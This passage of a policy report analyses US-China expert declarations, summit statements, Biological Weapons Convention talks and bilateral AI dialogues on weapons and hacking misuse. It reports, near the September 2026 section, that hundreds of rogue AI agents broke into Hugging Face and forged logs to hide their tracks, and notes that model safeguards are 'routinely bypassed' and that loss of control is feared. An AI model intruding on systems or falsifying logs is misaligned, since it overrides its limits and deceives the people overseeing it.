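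Participants at the fifth meeting, in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, returned to misuse but now put hacking first. Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell all signed again, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories asked states to recognise a "common threat" from the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and biology to follow "on a slower timeline".

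Their evidence on biology is mixed. They write that in two years the best models went from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. In controlled studies, models helped people write virology protocols substantially more than the internet alone did. The effect on hands-on laboratory work was smaller. As of mid-2025, models could help non-experts with only some steps. The signatories nevertheless call the safeguards inside current models "fragile and routinely bypassed".

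The London proposals are much more concrete than the Beijing red lines. Companies that keep their models private should train them harder to refuse dangerous requests, verify the identity of users who want sensitive help, and watch for misuse. Those measures do little for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so developers of these models should filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. Government evaluators should get early access to models that might give significant uplift, under a tiered system like the one used for biological laboratories. Suppliers of synthetic DNA should have to screen their orders.

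But the scientists asked for more on hacking than on biological misuse. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delayed release, and to write these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They proposed no such compact for models' biological abilities. The only measure against biological misuse that they wanted governments to make mandatory was DNA screening, which applies to the DNA synthesis industry rather than AI developers.

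The London text is also narrower than the Beijing one. It omits nuclear and chemical weapons and the phrase "red line", and it replaces "actors" with "non-state actors". The English original and the official Chinese translation still differ on whom it covers. In English, non-state actors include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while in Chinese they are actors without government authorisation. A gang that a government secretly pays is non-governmental under the English definition, but may fall outside the Chinese one if the payment counts as authorisation. Resolution 1540 is similarly unclear about the A.Q. Khan network.

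A second difference is that states should "commit to prevention efforts" in the English text, but commit to working together on prevention in the Chinese text. The difference is small, since another passage in the English text calls for coordinated action. Still, a government could satisfy the English sentence by acting alone, as Sheehan expects, without agreeing on anything with its rival.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

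The largest public appeal on the subject is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed it. The Chinese signatories include Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu, signed as a company, but no leading American developer did.

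They asked governments for an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The appeal mentions "engineered pandemics" among the dangers, but the campaign deliberately endorses no particular red line. This must have made the signatures easier to collect, because people who disagree about where to draw the lines could still sign.

Weapons appear only on the campaign's website, as one of ten examples. The suggested rule would bar companies from deploying AI that would "facilitate the development" of such weapons or breach the biological and chemical conventions. The rule omits the Beijing signatories' word "substantially", so a model that taught university chemistry well might break it. For some examples, the campaign notes who has already accepted them. It lists the United States and China for human control over nuclear launch, and Chinese and American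 scientists for the ban on self-replication. It lists nobody for the weapons example, even though the Beijing signatories accepted a weapons rule in the same document as the ban on self-replication. This may be an oversight, but it suggests that the campaigners did not regard weapons assistance as their best case of agreement between rivals.

Participants in the campaign's workshops agreed on help with CBRN weapons as one of six areas of concern. The campaign's list of governments and international bodies represented there includes the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, but neither the United States nor China. Researchers from American and Asian AI companies attended, which gives the result some weight, but the workshops are poor evidence of the two governments' views. People who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines also probably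 favour them already.

With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement that the signatories wanted. The last step in the campaign's plan for 2026 was a UN resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers that would only open negotiations, so the plan could have succeeded and still missed the deadline. The definitions were also unfinished. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that participants in closed-door sessions at a conference that built on the appeal were still exploring how to set "measurable and enforceable" thresholds.

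The experts have agreed more easily on what to study. The 2025 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting with representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and of 11 countries, including the United States and China, according to Euronews (2025). It proposes research on how to assess AI systems, make them trustworthy and control them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives growing misuse as one reason for the update. A shared research agenda may eventually supply the tests that a weapons red line needs, but it places no limits on AI in the meantime.

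### What Track 2 participants say about biology

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. R. David Edelman of MIT and Brookings, an American participant, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (July 2026) that the talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. He thought it "clear that both countries are concerned" about non-state actors using AI for biological or cyber attacks. He said a range of people, "the Chinese included", had told the Americans that they worried about AI and bioterrorism.

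This is direct testimony of a shared interest from someone who has heard the Chinese side in private for seven years. But Edelman did not think it would easily lead to talks between the presidents. Edelman asked whether Xi and Trump could discuss "something that sensitive" and answered, "Who knows. That's a pretty tall order." Hass, asking where official progress was practical, said the most pressing issues seemed to be cyber threats and threats to critical infrastructure.

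Edelman did not explain why biology is sensitive. One plausible reason, based on Paxton's argument about the security dilemma, is that a conversation about how AI could help terrorists develop pathogens soon turns to how it could help states do so. If so, the rivals' leaders may find it awkward to discuss the topic on which their fears overlap most.

### What Chinese experts proposed in May 2026

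Around the Beijing summit, several Chinese experts published ideas for cooperation on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises four of these pieces, including an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks. The four differ on what to address first.

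| Author | Leading concern | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Yes, together with hacking |
| Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua | Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes, further down the list |
| Cai Cuihong, Fudan | Cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud | Not listed |
| CICIR essay | Loss of control over AI | Only as a possible result of losing control |

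Xiao comes closest to claiming that rivals can agree on weapons misuse. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and wants the two countries to work on narrow areas where both clearly face the same risk. Xiao's suggestions include exchanges on how to test models, joint or parallel exercises, shared terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. None of these is a rule about what a model may tell a user. Xiao is also Edelman's counterpart in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. This confirms that the Chinese concern Edelman reported is real, but the two have talked to each other for years, so their accounts are not independent.

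Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, starts from the November 2024 understanding that humans must control nuclear weapons. Sun proposes inviting Britain, France and Russia to join it, and perhaps extending it to other strategic weapons. Sun lists biological risks and help for terrorists later, among the non-military problems, after loss of control and the tendency of models to make things up. Sun calls for mutually acceptable "red lines" on the use of AI inside nuclear command systems, and Cai also uses the phrase for nuclear command. When these Chinese authors wrote of red lines between the two countries, they meant limits on the governments' own use of AI.

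Cai's omission of biology may not mean much in so short a list. Cai's conditions for cooperation are more informative. Cai says that China would not accept safety rules defined by the United States alone, and that security should not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI or open-source models. Even someone who fears bioterrorism as much as the London signatories do could raise the second objection to their advice to filter the training data of open-weight models.

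The CICIR essay instead treats biology as one of several fields, including nuclear security and finance, where loss of control over AI could cause security problems. In that account, the danger comes from the AI system itself, so stopping terrorists from using chatbots would not remove it.

Biological risks had become more prominent by the September summit. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun named AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as shared risks. Sun suggested that each government name the departments responsible and that the two governments agree on which incidents require notification. These steps would apply equally to all three risks.

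### How much the statements count for

These experts cannot commit a government to anything. Edelman sees that as an advantage of Track 2, because officials can adopt an idea or deny any connection with it. The statements also come from fewer people than their number suggests. Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell signed at Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London. Xue Lan signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai and joined the Global Call. In April 2026 he also appeared with Zeng Yi and two Western academics on Capitol Hill, where they warned of existential risk from AI (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2026). Scientists who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to attend such meetings, so a unanimous statement is weak evidence that few other scientists would disagree.

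Still, unofficial talks between experts do sometimes help bring about official ones. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. But years of unofficial talks had not settled what the governments would discuss there. Hass calls the official meeting "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve.

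In May 2026 Sun proposed extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and suggested that Track 2 talks begin working out the definition. In November Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The sequence is suggestive, but nobody has documented a causal link. The Beijing scientists' red line on weapons assistance was more than two and a half years old by then, and the two presidents had announced nothing comparable about it.

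## What do summit declarations and UN texts say, and who signed them?

Two months after the scientists in Beijing signed their red lines, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union described the same danger in a statement at a summit in Seoul. The Seoul statement has the most exact wording on weapons assistance of any declaration from the four global AI summits governments have held since 2023. China did not adopt it, but China, the United States and the EU all joined the broader declarations from Bletchley Park in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026. Rivals may be less likely to sign a text the more exactly it names weapons assistance. The record partly fits this idea, but there are few texts to test it on, and governments withhold signatures for many reasons.

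### The texts compared

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, says the participants were especially concerned about misuse and loss of control in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not mention weapons or specify who might misuse the technology. "Biotechnology" could refer to a terrorist's pathogen or to an accident at a drug company.

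The ministers in Seoul were much more specific. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with the "development, production, acquisition or use of chemical or biological weapons". This is close to a definition of weapons assistance and covers every stage from development to use, whereas the Beijing scientists named only design and otherwise referred to the biological and chemical weapons conventions. The ministers' "meaningfully", like the scientists' "substantially", implies a threshold but doesn't specify it.

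The ministers left out nuclear weapons, although they affirmed the importance of acting consistently with Resolution 1540, which covers nuclear weapons. They recognised that such a capability could be dangerous "without appropriate mitigations", but left those mitigations to be decided later. The statement prohibited nothing, so a government could adopt it and still let its developers release any model.

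The declarations from Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi a year later contain nothing about weapons. The UN General Assembly's main resolutions on AI in general also leave them out. The United States led the first, in March 2024, on safe and trustworthy AI for development. China led the second, that July, on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. A third, in August 2025, set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue between governments. The two 2024 resolutions cover only non-military AI, but this does not explain why they leave out weapons assistance, since a terrorist who asks a commercial chatbot about nerve agents is using non-military AI.

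| Text | Words on weapons of mass destruction | Names non-state actors? | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | None; mentions "biotechnology" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "development, production, acquisition or use of chemical or biological weapons" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | No | No | Yes | Yes |
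| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three UN General Assembly resolutions, 2024–2025 | None | No | No vote | No vote | Not a UN member |

The Assembly adopted all three resolutions without a vote. That is weaker evidence of support than a signature, because it shows only that no country objected strongly enough to demand a vote.

New Delhi drew the most support of the four summits. The AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, and so did Iran and Israel. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration included no concrete commitments. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text, and on security the participants noted only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security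 aspects remains important".

### Did the weapons wording keep China away?

Sources disagree about whether China signed in Seoul. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) reports that Chinese representatives and companies signed "ministerial and business statements" there. But the official lists of signatories to the ministers' statement do not include China, whether in the statement itself, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, or the Japanese record, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024). MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported the same day that China had attended but was not part of the agreement. The foundation may have conflated the ministers' statement with a separate one for companies.

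China probably chose not to adopt the Seoul statement. Japan's ministry lists 19 governments as main participants in the Seoul ministers' sessions, and China is the only one of them that did not adopt it. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the statement. But neither is on Japan's list, so their absence may mean that they did not take part rather than that they objected.

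China's reasons for this choice are less clear. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting and not to the leaders' session the day before. At that session, ten countries and the EU agreed on their own declaration, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Being left out of the leaders' session might explain why China did not endorse the outcome of the ministers' meeting. But CSIS also reports that the invitations followed the same pattern at Bletchley, where China did join the declaration.

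The ministers' statement also went beyond Bletchley in ways that had little to do with terrorists. The ministers planned for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to share data and jointly write testing guidelines. China had no such institute at the time. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. Beijing had reason to be wary of thresholds written largely by the United States and its allies. James Lewis recalls in the CEPA article that in talks on conventional arms, China always proposed thresholds that covered American weapons and left out its own. A government that has done this is likely to suspect others of doing the same.

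Chinese diplomats are willing to discuss weapons and terrorists. China voted for Resolution 1540, and its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, though it did not mention any weapon. Unlike both texts, the Seoul statement linked weapons of mass destruction to what a commercial AI model can do.

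A second summit, on military AI, took place in Seoul in September 2024. The governments that endorsed its Blueprint for Action agreed that AI should not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, whether to states or to non-state actors, and that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. China opted out, "likely for strategic reasons", according to the same Canadian foundation's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). Two months later, Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in the statement with Biden. For that principle, at least, the setting seems to have mattered more than the content, since China accepted it in a meeting with the American president after declining to endorse a text containing it in an American ally's capital.

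The Paris summit also counts against the hypothesis, because the United States refused to sign a statement that had no weapons wording to deter it, while China supported the text. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance warned about "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025). Britain also declined to sign, partly because the statement was vague. A government spokesperson complained that it did not do enough to address the harder questions about national security.

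On balance the hypothesis is weak. The two texts that spell out weapons assistance lack China's support, but both came from 2024 meetings in Seoul, so they don't show whether China objected to the wording, the host or the other participants. Still, no summit declaration that names weapons assistance has the support of all three of the United States, China and the EU. Anyone who cites the summits as proof that the rivals agree on this red line has to rely on the Bletchley Declaration's reference to "biotechnology".

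What happened to the Seoul wording on weapons is probably more informative than China's missing signature. The ministers wanted proposals on dangerous capabilities and risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi one contains any thresholds. China could not have stopped the governments that adopted the Seoul statement from finishing this work among themselves. Yet the next two summits dropped the weapons wording, as the hosts turned towards investment, access and economic growth.

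Lewis thinks that every additional participant makes a meaningful agreement harder, and that the United Nations is the wrong place to begin because its membership is so diffuse. Seoul and New Delhi fit this view, since 28 parties adopted the specific text in Seoul and 92 endorsed the empty one in New Delhi. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Bletchley had about as many participants as Seoul and produced a much vaguer text.

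### Trump's verification pledge

At the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump called on every nation to join the United States in ending the development of biological weapons "once and for all" (The Washington Times, 2025). He then announced that the United States would lead a campaign to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

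This was a pledge to use AI to check whether governments are secretly making biological weapons. It would not have stopped a chatbot from helping a terrorist make one, but it bears on whether rivals can check on each other, which has always been the weakest part of agreements about biology. Negotiators spent years on a legally binding protocol to verify compliance with the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States refused to support the result. An American president who wanted verification would have been reversing more than two decades of policy. Lucas Fluegel calls the convention "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings" in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment.

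The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a veteran of the convention's meetings, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan for how the system would work. From the recording, the blogger judged that Trump read the promise from a script and improvised the remarks around it, including the hope that the UN could "play a constructive role". If so, the promise was probably official policy, though it had little detail.

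Other governments and experts took the proposal more seriously than this might suggest. Russia, which had spent years spreading disinformation about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, called it "brilliant". In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, which Emma Ohlson of Pace University read to a UN committee, Lentzos (2025) called the new attention to verification, including with AI, both an opportunity and a responsibility. Fluegel found both strong scepticism and significant enthusiasm among specialists, but nobody who thought AI could fill the gap by itself. Fluegel advised treating the speech as a political opening and worrying less about its technical merits. A president keen on exporting American AI might, for example, pay for tools that help poorer countries with biomedical research and with the voluntary reports that members file under the convention.

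The technical objection is that the same equipment and methods can produce a medicine or a weapon. Lewis recalls that negotiators once considered restricting breweries, because their equipment can also grow dangerous microbes. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show it was involved in making weapons. Lewis describes the strike as a mistake. AI could sift far more images, shipping records and scientific papers than analysts could in 1998, and might well find suspicious sites faster. But it would still have to infer what people intended from equipment that has innocent uses, and a government accused on the basis of an American algorithm's output would have little reason to trust it.

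The day after Trump's speech, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump had proposed that the United States lead an effort to enforce an existing treaty with the help of AI, while Kratsios was objecting to international control of AI itself. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, but they are hard to combine. A verification system that "everyone can trust" needs someone to choose its data, test it and settle disputes about its findings. China and Russia would be unlikely to leave that to the United States, and an international body with those powers would be governing at least one use of AI.

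### What the convention's meetings did next

The members of the convention met in Geneva that December. A working group had been drafting recommendations to strengthen the treaty since 2023, and delegates hoped to finish its report that week but failed. Member states might have discussed the pledge at the annual meeting that followed, but it lasted a single day because Russia, which had praised the pledge, blocked the agenda.

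The United States submitted no working paper on its idea and instead held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists three discussion questions, starting with "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their reports to the convention, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and detect outbreaks caused by an attack. DiNanno also proposed using it to improve the screening of DNA orders so that malicious buyers could not get dangerous material. That proposal comes closest to the red line on weapons assistance, though it would control DNA sales and place no limits on AI models. According to The Trench, DiNanno mentioned AI's possible role in verification only in passing. DiNanno discussed verification itself in the last paragraph, without mentioning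 AI.

The working group met again in February 2026. In *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), Richard Guthrie, who has long reported on the convention's meetings, describes a clear consensus that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up a new group on compliance and verification. This is progress on a subject that had been stuck for two decades. But the United States wanted the new group to focus on Articles I and II, which ban states from developing or keeping biological weapons and require them to destroy any they have, while many others wanted a wider scope.

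This dispute matters for weapons assistance. Article III of the convention forbids states from helping anyone else acquire biological weapons, and Article IV requires them to prevent such weapons within their own territory. A government that let its companies' AI models help a weapon maker would most plausibly break these two articles. Under the scope that the United States proposed, the new group would study how to check governments' own weapons programmes and might never consider what governments let others do.

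Shortly before the August session, researchers used AI to design new viruses, which were harmless to people and meant to attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, warned that a gap might open between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recounts that the delegates then spent the week on older disputes about sanctions, export restrictions, who may give money to a trust fund, and how much power to give the annual meeting.

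The United States questioned whether verification measures should be "legally-binding", much as it had opposed a binding protocol in 2001. It also tried to delete a sentence about the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines. Tianjin University developed these principles for scientists' codes of conduct with Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies. An earlier draft had used the word "endorse", and China said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". If the two powers cannot easily agree on how strongly to support a voluntary code that their own institutions helped write, a binding rule on what AI models may tell scientists looks very distant.

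By the end of August, delegates in Geneva had provisionally agreed on about 93.5% of the draft report, including most of the passages on what the new verification group should discuss. They had also made progress on a scientific advisory body that would report to member states every year. Such a body could give the United States and China a common account of how much AI helps people make biological weapons, which they may disagree about. Russia and Iran had been the main objectors in recent sessions, so US-China rivalry is not the only obstacle. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also reports progress on the advisory body but describes export controls as deeply contested.

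The provisional agreement counts only if the members adopt the whole report by consensus. When the August session ended, they had five negotiating days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

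More than 14 months after Trump's speech, the AI verification system does not exist. Guthrie's daily reports from February and August record no American proposal for one. At most, the convention's members may soon decide to start another group in 2027 to discuss how verification might work.

### China's plan and Britain's proposal

China published its own programme, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It proposed that countries assess AI risks, build systems for testing models, share information about threats and trace how people use AI services to prevent abuse. A joint test of whether models help with biological weapons would fit these proposals. But the plan mentions neither weapons of mass destruction nor terrorists, although China's shorter 2023 initiative did name terrorists. Much of the plan concerns infrastructure, data, standards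 and help for developing countries, where China has more to gain from a broad international following.

Britain made the most recent proposal on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Weapons assistance is not listed separately, but disclosure or independent checks could cover it, for instance if governments agreed to report cases in which a model had helped someone work on a pathogen.

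The G20 has no text to sign yet, but the United States, China, Russia and the EU are all full members, so all four could take part from the first day. If British negotiators put the Seoul sentence on chemical and biological weapons into a draft, China's response would be much better evidence of whether it objects to the wording than its absence in 2024 was.

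## What have Washington and Beijing agreed with each other?

The United States and China have made more progress on AI in direct talks than in large forums like the G20. Since 2023, both governments have confirmed that they agreed to talk about AI, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They have announced no joint rule against AI help with weapons of mass destruction. The closest official statement came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in May 2026 that coming talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors. China's announcement of the same talks did not include that aim.

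Most of the evidence comes from *readouts*, the summaries that governments publish after a meeting. Each government writes its own and stresses what suits it, so a commitment that both publish is much better evidence of agreement than one that a single official describes on television.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a diplomat responsible for North American affairs led the Chinese side. They issued no joint statement. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). Beijing also called the talks constructive,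 but said its delegation had protested American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither government mentioned biological weapons or terrorists in its public account of the talks.

When the United States complained in Geneva about the "misuse" of AI, the word covered things it thought the Chinese government itself was doing. Xi spoke of misuse too in 2026. Someone who hears both governments condemn it may picture a terrorist with a chatbot, while each government is thinking of the other's conduct.

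Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Both governments announced, in almost the same words, that the two presidents had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks with producing this understanding. It required little of either side. The United States had already made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and was asking China to match it.

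The Lima understanding covers the decision to launch, but not the information behind it. Suppose an AI early-warning system shows that missiles will land in ten minutes, and the president, with no time to check, orders a launch. A human made the decision, so the government has complied with the understanding. The understanding also covers only the two states' own arsenals, so neither government would be breaking it if an AI model helped a terrorist group build a bomb.

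After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Bessent afterwards called the coming talks on AI "protocols" one of the summit's three "most important achievements", alongside those on trade and investment. According to Concordia AI, Bessent said the talks were meant to keep "powerful AI models" out of the hands of non-state actors.

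Chinese officials gave AI far less prominence. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang went through the results at length on the last evening of the visit without mentioning AI. He listed subjects on which the two countries would hold more exchanges, including public health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement, and described the presidents' tour of the Temple of Heaven and a plan to bring 50,000 young Americans to China.

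China confirmed the AI talks four days later, when a journalist asked about them. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance, but did not mention terrorists, weapons or any other specific risk. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had been slightly more forthcoming before the summit, saying the two sides should "check brakes before setting off", a phrase that could apply to almost any danger from AI.

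The two countries therefore signed no AI safety pact in Beijing. Guo described an agreement to hold talks, and Bessent described a protocol that the two countries would set up later. Looking back four months later, Stan (2026) found in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing on AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue. Chinese officials may have accepted Bessent's aim in private, but they did not do so in their published statements.

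The gap fits a wider pattern at this summit. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' readouts and finds "a mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a relationship of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity". Chinese officials later put "respect" in front of those two words. According to Wang's briefing, respect means that each country must honour the other's social system, core interests and "right to development".

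In September Guo called the AI dialogue "integral" to the U.S.-China relationship, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). If Beijing sees the dialogue as part of the overall relationship, it may suspend the dialogue when the relationship sours. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan, even though the talks would have made both countries safer. Both would also be safer if terrorists got no help from AI, but that shared interest may not keep the AI dialogue going.

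Bessent's aim also concerns who has a powerful model, rather than what help the model gives. Taken literally, it would stop developers from releasing powerful open-weight models, since anyone can download them, including terrorists. Most leading Chinese developers release models this way, while the leading American ones keep their best models private, so the restriction would affect China most. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that same week against using security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, which suggests that Chinese officials might resist such a proposal. Beijing would find it easier to accept a rule about what public chatbots may say, but Bessent did not describe such a rule.

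Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They took about eighteen.

### Washington, September 2026

In early September, Reuters reported what the Americans wanted to discuss, in an article The Jerusalem Post published as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. They wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI systems. They had also raised the idea of asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. They planned to complain that Chinese companies were training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The reported agenda did not include biological weapons.

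Recent events help explain the focus on hacking. In July nearly 700 rogue AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to cover their tracks. Washington also feared that a Chinese developer would soon match Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. In May the United States said it aimed to keep models from dangerous people, but by September it was at least as worried about what the models might do to computer networks.

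The self-policing proposal was described by one anonymous source, and neither government announced it as a result of the September summit. It would have been hard to carry out, because Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot would have had to share security information with each other, or at least with each other's governments. In June, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of stealing from an Anthropic model by distillation. The arrangement could later cover attempts to build weapons, since a company that noticed a suspicious user could warn others before the user switched models, but the Americans reportedly proposed it only for cyberattacks.

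Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, discussed AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng during trade negotiations in New York on 20 September, not in the talks devoted exclusively to AI that Reuters had expected. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one sentence, after three paragraphs on economics and trade. The officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). American officials announced plans for the channel before the presidents met, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out, so the summit's most concrete result on AI owed little to the leaders' own conversation.

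On the morning of 24 September, Trump promised to discuss AI with Xi but said he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi apparently wanted more. He told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese readout described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) also contrasts Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs.

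Xi's phrase is the closest these Chinese readouts come to the red line on weapons assistance. It could cover a terrorist who asks a chatbot about pathogens, but it could equally cover fraud, fake videos or American hacking. Washington had also used the word "misuse" in Geneva to criticise China itself.

When the summit ended, each government published a short passage on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The wording is so similar that officials must have negotiated it together, so the passages are the best evidence of what the two sides agreed in 2026. The two governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Neither passage names a risk. Perhaps nobody proposed mentioning misuse by terrorists, or perhaps somebody objected.

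The passages differ slightly on timing. The White House and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, said that the next exchange would be "by November", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said that it would be in November. Both sides wrote of a "next" exchange, so they presumably counted the New York talks as the first.

The other difference is the name of the technology. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's State Council published its own English text a day later and used "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy shows the risk of relying on one government's account of what both agreed.

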